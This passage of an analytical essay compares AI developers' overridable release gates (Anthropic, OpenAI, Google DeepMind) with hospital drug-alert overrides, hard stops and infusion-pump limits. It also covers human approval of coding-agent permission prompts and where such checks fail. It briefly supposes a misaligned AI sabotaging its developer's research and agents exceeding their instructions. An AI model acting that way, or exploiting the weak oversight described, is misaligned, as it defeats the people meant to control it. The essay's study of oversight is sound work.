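*d* > *h*/*H*.

If the careful developer's model is a quarter as harmful as the others, pausing backfires once more than a quarter of its users switch to them. If the models are about equally harmful, pausing cannot backfire in this way, even if every user switches. The argument depends on the developer being safer than its rivals, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself.

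The calculation also leaves out how a leading company's pause would affect its competitors. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company's releases push others to hurry, its pause would slow them a little, which counts in favour of pausing. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The *marginal risk argument* applies the same reasoning to a single release. It holds that a release is acceptable because it adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Let *p* be the chance that the model leads to a catastrophe, and *s* the share of that danger that would exist anyway because people would use a rival's model instead. The marginal risk is

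(1 − *s*)*p*.

With *p* at 1% and *s* at 90%, the release adds a risk of only 0.1%. But *s* can be that high only when one model can substitute for another, as when an attacker could switch to a competitor's chatbot. It is close to zero for harm that comes from the model itself. If a company's own AI sabotages the research entrusted to it, the existence of a reckless rival doesn't reduce the damage. So the argument can be reasonable for misuse but still fail for a misaligned model working inside its developer.

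The marginal argument also fails when every developer uses it. Ten developers with interchangeable models could each truthfully say that withholding theirs would change almost nothing, yet the danger would fall a great deal if all ten withheld their models. Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy, where it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's own contribution is small. When it relies on a marginal argument in a high-risk situation, it must also report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

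### Who can say yes at Anthropic

Anthropic's main decision document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

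In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. They have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust's trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company.

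The board and the Trust ordinarily learn of the decision after it is made, but they must explicitly approve it when a marginal risk argument plays a major role. A stronger check is sensible there because that is where competitive pressure enters the reasoning. However, someone has to decide whether the role was "major", and an executive who wants to avoid the extra approval has a reason to justify the decision on other grounds.

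The policy requires Anthropic to either follow the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track noteworthy deviations and disclose them, generally in a later report. This resembles an exception record, but nobody has to sign the entry before the deviation begins, and the public may not read about it for months.

Some commitments do require delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to models the policy calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

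- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

Under a third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is markedly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay.

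These commitments leave a large gap. Neither of the first two applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's leaders decide on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, as they did for Astra, and under the OpenAI framework the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The current framework, announced in 2025, added a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall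 risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

The clause allows adjustments based on marginal risk, under certain conditions. One of these, public acknowledgement, would make an adjustment easier to challenge than a silent one. But OpenAI's leaders use their own judgement to decide whether the conditions are met.

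That framework may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way, though OpenAI still applied the 2025 rules to Astra on 1 September. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. It is also unclear how the staff who prepare the evidence are organised, because OpenAI disputes that it broke up its preparedness team in July and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

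Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first policy. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before an external launch. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

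| Developer | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026 policy) | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | The policy names nobody for ordinary cases | Redacted Risk Reports every three to six months, with separate analyses of some models in between |
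| OpenAI (2025 framework) | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board | Findings with each frontier release, and an acknowledgement if it adjusts requirements because of a rival |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 framework) | An internal governance body | Not specified | Model cards, and framework reports on some models |

All three gates can be overridden. OpenAI gives its board the clearest power to reverse a release, and Anthropic has more detailed rules than OpenAI for explaining a release.

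### Whether an interested party's judgement is a gate at all

Critics object that a gate is of little use if the people who want the release also decide whether to make an exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, calls the standard for High-capability safeguards "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. When a standard is vague, it is hard to show that a written reason for an override conflicts with it.

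The usual reply is that insiders decide but others can see their decisions, so insiders face consequences for bad ones. Suppose an executive gains 10 from a doubtful release and would lose 30 if outsiders showed that it was reckless. The risk of exposure deters this executive only if it is above one in three. Publication, outside review and protection for staff who speak up can all raise that risk.

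Publishing a company's reasons doesn't always let outsiders judge them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private data on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions could also protect Anthropic's competitive position, so readers can't easily tell which consideration mattered more.

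Outside review added a public disagreement that Anthropic's own report lacked. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disputed how confidently Anthropic could say that they were below the threshold. This suggests that METR wasn't just trying to please the company. But the review appeared on 5 November and covered the models as they stood on 15 July, so it could affect Anthropic's reputation and its next decision, but not the decision under review.

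Anthropic's policy sets a faster timetable for formal external review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. However, the policy requires a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company also doesn't have to wait for the reviewers before going ahead, though it hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Amodei has since brought in embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. They could see evidence earlier, but their access doesn't let them stop a release.

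The Trust may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share offering documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, requiring the Trust to approve a marginal risk argument constrains the company only as long as the founders support that requirement.

Staff are the best-informed check, and they can object before a release. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, with the option to do so anonymously and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

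These channels work best when someone has skipped a step. An employee can report that nobody wrote the required analysis, or that a safeguard described in the last report was switched off. But the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that a risk is worth taking. If they follow the procedure but judge badly, there is no breach for an employee to report, though an employee who disagrees can still publish that opinion.

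## How prescribers respond to warnings they can dismiss

How well an overridable gate works depends on the judgement of the people who can override it. AI companies make too few release decisions for anyone to measure that judgement reliably. Hospitals provide far more evidence, because doctors who prescribe by computer can see thousands of warnings a year and can dismiss most of them with a click.

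### From the order to the click

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software compares it with the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function. If the order matches a rule, the software pauses it and shows a warning. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. Hospitals call this kind of warning a *soft stop*.

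Many of the warning rules are broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy warnings at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. A warning appears if the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug being ordered or to another drug in the same class. For example, an order for codeine triggers a warning if the patient has a recorded allergy to morphine. In 2023, only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy warnings involved an order for the exact drug listed in the patient's record.

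The patient records behind a warning can also be wrong. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. One clinician explained that staff had long ago recorded itching, a common side effect of opioids, as an allergy, so the warning returned with every new opioid order. Members of the committees that approve warnings said their colleagues feared missing a danger more than warning too often. The hospital rarely retired old warnings. A member of its information systems team considered a warning very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time.

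### How often doctors override

The *override rate* is the share of warnings after which people proceed anyway. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found rates from 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found averages from 46% to 96%, almost the same range.

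Some recent counts are higher still. Doctors at the Birmingham hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.7 million interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. It covers alerts other than allergy and drug-interaction warnings, such as reminders to verify a patient's medicines. Of about 1,500 different alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time.

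Override rates are much lower for some carefully targeted warnings. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genetic tests showed that they break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but the study's counts imply a rate of about 4% when the patient had not.

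*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports a similar pattern for drug interactions. The odds that a clinician would accept a warning were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. Clinicians seem to treat past use as evidence of safety. That is often reasonable, but a drug a patient has tolerated can still cause harm later.

### How often they are right to

An *appropriate override* is one that independent reviewers judge to have been right under stated criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, doctors and nurses drew up criteria for each type of warning from guidelines and clinical experience, then checked overrides against patients' charts. For example, giving a drug despite a dose warning could be appropriate if the patient had already tolerated that dose.

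Three of those studies show how much the results vary. The figures are the percentage of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. A dash means the review gives no figure.

| Type of warning | Teaching hospital, 2009–2012 | Outpatient care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 96.5% | 92% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 12% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82% | – |
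| Dose | – | – | 43.9% |
| Patient's age | – | 39% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | – | 12% | 87.5% |

Doctors were usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug warnings. For drug-interaction warnings, their record ranged from very poor to good across studies. Intensive-care staff watch patients closely, which may make it safer for them to give a risky combination. The results may also differ because the studies covered different sets of interactions.

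In the intensive-care figures, the override rate was a poor guide to whether overrides were justified. Staff overrode about 97% of both dose and kidney warnings, but reviewers approved of only 44% of the dose overrides, compared with 88% of the kidney ones. Staff overrode just 2.3% of the warnings about a patient's age, and most of those overrides were mistakes.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that were linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the average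 prescriber's overrides may have been appropriate more often.

Reviewers in these studies usually agreed with each other. Their scores on Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers therefore applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient or too strict.

Inappropriate overrides are also associated with more injuries from drugs. All five studies that tracked these injuries in the review by Poly and colleagues found this association, and Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk. If one override in five is inappropriate and each of those is six times as likely to injure the patient as an appropriate one, inappropriate overrides account for 60% of the injuries that follow overrides. These studies can't show that heeding the warnings would have prevented every injury,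 and van der Sijs and colleagues caution that some would have happened anyway.

### What a 90% override rate can mean

A hospital where doctors override 90% of warnings could have poor warnings, poor decisions or both. Suppose three hospitals each issue 1,000 warnings, and doctors at each hospital override 900. A warning is correct if the doctor should change the order, and false if not.

| Hospital | Correct, overridden | Correct, heeded | False, overridden | False, heeded | Overrides that were right |
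|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor warnings, good decisions | 5 | 95 | 895 | 5 | 99% |
| Good warnings, poor decisions | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Poor warnings, poor decisions | 180 | 20 | 720 | 80 | 80% |

Doctors at the first hospital are excellent at spotting the warnings that matter. Doctors at the other two override 90% of warnings whether they are correct or false, so they are no better than chance at telling which is which. At the third hospital, 80% of overrides are still right, but only because 80% of the warnings are false.

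The earlier model of a release gate explains why. Here *p* is the share of warnings that are correct, and people override a share *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the false ones, so

override rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

share of overrides that are right = (1 − *p*)*b* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

If doctors ignore the content of warnings, they override valid and false warnings at the same rate, and the share of overrides that are appropriate equals the share of warnings that are false. A reviewer who finds that 80% of overrides were appropriate therefore learns little about the doctors' skill without also knowing how many of the warnings were false. Finding that out means reviewing the warnings that doctors heeded as well as those they overrode.

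*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 200 overridden warnings and 182 others, and found that only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so warnings in general are probably relevant more often. But a doctor who dismissed every warning in this sample unread would have been right about 93% of the time.

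The Birmingham figures seem to reflect both poor warnings and inattention. Seven in ten warnings concerned a drug that the patient had received before, so many were probably false. But doctors overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% of those about milder ones. If they had been weighing each warning, severity should have made more difference. Masud and colleagues take both explanations seriously, and report that doctors at the hospital often expect a false warning and dismiss it with whatever reason is quickest to select.

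### Why people stop reading

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who have seen many unimportant warnings to dismiss new ones without weighing them. Researchers disagree about its cause. People may have too much to process and be unable to separate useful warnings from useless ones, or they may get used to a warning however much time they have.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

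If overload led clinicians to dismiss alerts, those with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts should have accepted fewer. The number of visits a clinician handled each year made no detectable difference. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that the clinician would accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

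To test whether clinicians got used to alerts, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance did not start high and then decline, as would be expected if clinicians were getting used to them. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, however, the response to notices about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

This evidence points more to repetition and clutter than to long hours. But visits per year is a crude measure of workload, because it doesn't capture how rushed a clinician was when a particular reminder appeared. Clinicians may also have good reason to decline a reminder they have already considered, so lower acceptance of repeats doesn't prove inattention. The drug warnings provide little evidence either way, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

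Later interviews also identified timing and relevance as causes. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing warnings that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. One clinician reported no fatigue, because the hospital's warnings were so poor that staff did not rely on them.

### What removing warnings achieves

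If useless warnings cause fatigue, removing them should help prescribers notice the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant warnings. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that improved or better-targeted warnings reduce prescribing errors and injuries.

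A fall in the override rate is weak evidence on its own. If the first hospital in the table removed 800 of the false warnings that its doctors override, its rate would drop from 90% to 50% even if nobody read the remaining 200 any more carefully. A better test is whether doctors heed more of the correct warnings, or whether fewer patients come to harm.

Many warnings look safe to remove. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Birmingham hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy warnings because the patient had taken the drug before, but they have not tested the effect of doing so. At the Mayo Clinic, the most problematic warning was a reminder to verify the medicines that a patient took before admission. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. The expert panel attributed this to doctors opening the task before pharmacists had finished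 their part of it, so better timing might fix the problem without removing the reminder.

Hospitals also have reason not to remove too many warnings, since even one that doctors usually ignore can change some orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that warnings improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, including 8 of 13 randomised trials, though most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. Better prescribing doesn't always make patients healthier, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of drug-interaction warnings on patients as unproven.

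### From prescriptions to AI releases

This kind of fatigue is unlikely to explain a bad decision to release an AI model. A typical clinician in New York received about 1,000 drug warnings and more than 4,000 reminders a year. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had written reports and weeks to consider GPT-6 Astra. A group that reviews a few failed gates a year has time to consider each one, though it may still decide badly for other reasons, such as pressure from a competitor.

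False alarms could still make a release committee less responsive to warnings, though more slowly. If a company repeatedly announces that it can't rule out a dangerous capability, and nothing bad follows, its leaders may take the next such finding less seriously. The hospital studies suggest this but can't confirm it, because none of them covered rare decisions that a group makes after long discussion.

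A company's override rate would also be almost meaningless because so few gates fail. If leaders overrode three of four failed gates in a year, the 95% confidence interval for their underlying rate would run from about 19% to 99%. Someone would have to review each override on its merits, as the hospital reviewers did, and also check the cases where leaders let a failed gate stop a deployment.

The hospital evidence applies more directly to the automated checks engineers see every day and to the permission prompts of *AI agents*, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. For example, a programmer using Anthropic's agent Claude Code may have to approve individual commands before it runs them. Like a prescriber, the programmer sees many requests, most of them harmless, and can allow each one with a click.

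Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate is ambiguous in the same way as a hospital's override rate.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

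In the release model, *a* was about 0.86. If users approve 97% of safe commands, *b*/*a* is only about 1.1, compared with 4.5 for the more careful reviewers in the earlier example. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different groups of people, but it suggests that approval hardly depended on whether a command was dangerous. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that would replace most of the prompts and that blocked 89% of the same commands.

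Other research suggests that the problem also affects careful people. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger evidently isn't enough to make people read the prompts.

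Prompts can also be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't usefully explain what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

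Letting users set rules in advance may not solve this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

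People object more often when the decision is bigger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, a release decision is more like approving a plan than approving a command, so there is reason to expect a release committee to think harder than a programmer answering the fiftieth prompt of the day.

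With Anthropic's automated check, people have fewer actions to review. The check lets safe actions through, blocks risky ones, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is more likely to work if they haven't already had to approve many harmless requests.

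## What happened when hospitals made some warnings impossible to dismiss

A hospital can stop its staff from clicking past important warnings instead of removing useless ones. In a 2018 systematic review described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, Powers and colleagues at Yale count an alert as a hard stop even if a third party, often a pharmacist or senior doctor in the same hospital, can lift it. Most hospital hard stops are therefore second-person approvals on the scale for AI releases, rather than hard blocks.

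Some studies use the term more loosely. In *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020) found that it covered some alerts that only needed a click before the doctor could continue and others that directed the doctor to phone the laboratory director. The review by Powers and colleagues also included forms with required fields, so its totals combine quite different designs.

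Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies to find out how well hard stops work and what unintended effects they have. Of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered, 11 found an improvement, and so did half of the studies that measured patients' health. Individual studies reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

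Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three of them. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Both kinds of reminder worked better than none, but neither worked better than the other. None of the four studies compared how often patients were harmed, so they are evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do, but not that hard stops make patients safer.

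### A trial that ended early

A randomised trial by Strom and colleagues, at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007, looked for harm. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, explain that it targeted prescriptions of warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

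The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to either a new alert or the existing phone calls. The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, so the researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

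The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, they applied the same test to orders that would have triggered the alert.

| | New alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, actual or hypothetical | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

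The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert, after adjusting for differences between clinicians. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, but the two groups still differed at the end.

The ten-minute limit probably makes the alert look more effective than it was. If a pharmacist phoned after 15 minutes and changed the clinician's mind, that didn't count as a success for the control group. But a clinician who received the alert and then obtained the drug through the pharmacy could still count as a success for the alert.

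Every month, the investigators also checked whether the alert had disrupted anyone's treatment. They found four such patients:

- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection.
- Two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six months, about a month early. The board had initially worried that withholding the alert from the control group might be unethical, because it was so sure the alert would work.

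Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they don't know whether the alert's benefits outweighed its harms, because nobody had checked how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The alert raised the rate of desired responses by about 44 percentage points. If it had the same effect per patient, it kept about 23 of the 52 patients off the combination, while disrupting treatment for 4. By this rough calculation, it did more good than harm unless a disruption was nearly six times as bad as receiving both drugs. A disruption could plausibly be that much worse, since many patients who take both drugs will not bleed, whereas a critically ill patient can't safely wait for an antibiotic. The board's decision was defensible, but the trial didn't show that the alert was harmful overall.

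The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It included an instruction to phone the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic. But when a clinician ordered warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic, the alert's only advice was to stop the antibiotic. It gave no instructions for patients who needed both drugs, and two of the four disruptions involved warfarin.

Similar delays may have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts in 2025, and fewer than one in six reported any outcomes for patients. The Philadelphia researchers found the delays because they had agreed to look for them every month.

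### Duplicate blood tests

A hard stop is less risky when it blocks a test the patient has already had that day. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) describes how the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, first used a pop-up warning about duplicates, which doctors ignored. The clinic then switched to a hard stop that blocks the order and shows the most recent result. A doctor who still wants the test can phone the laboratory and explain why.

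The clinic's medical staff vetted an initial list of a dozen tests, which later grew to nearly 1,300. Doctors asked to remove only a handful, and they used the phone route for 3% of orders. Gary Procop, who helped lead the project, said it worked because calling took extra effort, and many doctors would rather skip the duplicate test than make the call.

*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared this hard stop with an alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the dismissible alert. The hard stop also saved more money per alert, $16.08 compared with $3.52.

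Some of this difference may be due to where the clinic used each alert. It used the hard stop at its main campus and the dismissible alert at its regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice and many might still give written orders to a clerk. The savings are even harder to compare. The hard stop saved about $17 per prevented test and the dismissible alert about $8, so the two probably prevented different mixes of tests. Still, doctors at the main campus had ignored a soft stop before the hard stop replaced it, which suggests that requiring a phone call made a difference.

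The clinic also looked for harm from the hard stop, which blocked 11,790 duplicate orders in its first two years. Procop (2014) found no reports of ill effects. Staff might not have reported every problem, but a doctor who could see that morning's result on the screen usually lost little when a repeat order was blocked.

### Tests for a gut infection

Many hospitals now use hard stops to limit testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber et al., 2023) reports that infections kill more than 12,000 people a year in the United States. But some patients carry the bacterium without being ill from it. If a laxative gives them diarrhoea and a doctor orders the test, they can test positive and receive antibiotics they don't need. Hospitals therefore often block the test for patients who have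 recently taken a laxative or had the same test.

The largest comparison covered 15 American hospitals that tried to reduce unnecessary C. diff tests over two years. The American College of Physicians' *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) reports that testing fell by 33% at nine hospitals with hard stops, 23% at four with soft stops and 21% at two where people intervened without the software. These figures are adjusted for differences such as the number of infections expected at each hospital. Before adjustment, testing fell by 24% with hard stops and 28% with soft stops. Hard stops therefore did better than soft stops only after adjustment, and by much less than in Cleveland.

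Individual hospitals have reported larger differences. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed hospital in New York State where 35 of 89 patients who tested positive had recently taken laxatives. The hospital first introduced a soft stop, and for six months a doctor contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test, but the official infection rate did not change. The hospital then blocked the test completely for patients on laxatives, and the rate fell.

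That fall does not prove that fewer patients were infected. Hospitals report a new case when a test is positive, so blocking tests lowers the reported rate even if as many people are ill. American hospitals also face financial penalties for high rates. To rule out missed infections, someone would have to follow the patients whose tests the hospital blocked.

*Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital* found a clear effect on testing but not on infections. After two hospitals began requiring approval for tests that failed the ordering criteria, those tests fell from 21.0% to 7.5% of all completed tests. The infection rate was 13% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 27% fall to a 5% rise.

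### Two limits on the same pump

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, allow an unusually direct comparison because the same device can have both soft and hard limits. "Smart" pumps check the dose against a library of limits for each drug. A nurse can override a soft limit, but must cancel and start again if the dose exceeds a hard limit.

In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (2019), Melton, Timmons and colleagues studied about 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati.

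| Response to an alert | Above the soft maximum | Above the hard maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode it | 8,075 (79%) | 0 |
| Cancelled or changed the dose | 2,093 (21%) | 160 (100%) |

Nurses hit the hard maximum about once in 2,300 starts, sometimes with doses many times the limit. The researchers examined 20 of these cases and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses seemed to be running the pump fast to fill its tubing before treatment. About three-quarters of the hard stops therefore seem to have been justified, but the sample is so small that the true share could be from about 51% to 91%.

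Many of the doses above the soft maximum exceeded it by only 20% to 50% and were well below the hard maximum. Some were probably deliberate. The hospital thus let nurses use their judgment on unusual doses but not extreme ones, so the hard maximum worked much like the spending cap in the savings model of Amador, Werning and Angeletos.

Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, studied five hospitals that added hard limits to their infusion pumps for drugs that raise blood pressure. The share of alerts that prevented an error rose from 23.0% to 37.3%, while alerts became slightly rarer. Together, these figures imply that the pumps prevented about 15 errors per 1,000 entries, up from about 11. The average excess over the soft limit also fell from 188% to 95%. Some of the improvement was automatic,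 because nurses cannot override a hard limit.

### Getting round the block

A nurse who reaches a pump's hard limit must either reprogram the dose or avoid the limit by leaving the safety software, according to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026). In the Cincinnati unit, staff ran 13% of infusions in a basic mode that has no dose limits. Melton and colleagues note that a nurse could cancel a blocked infusion and restart it in this mode without seeing another alert.

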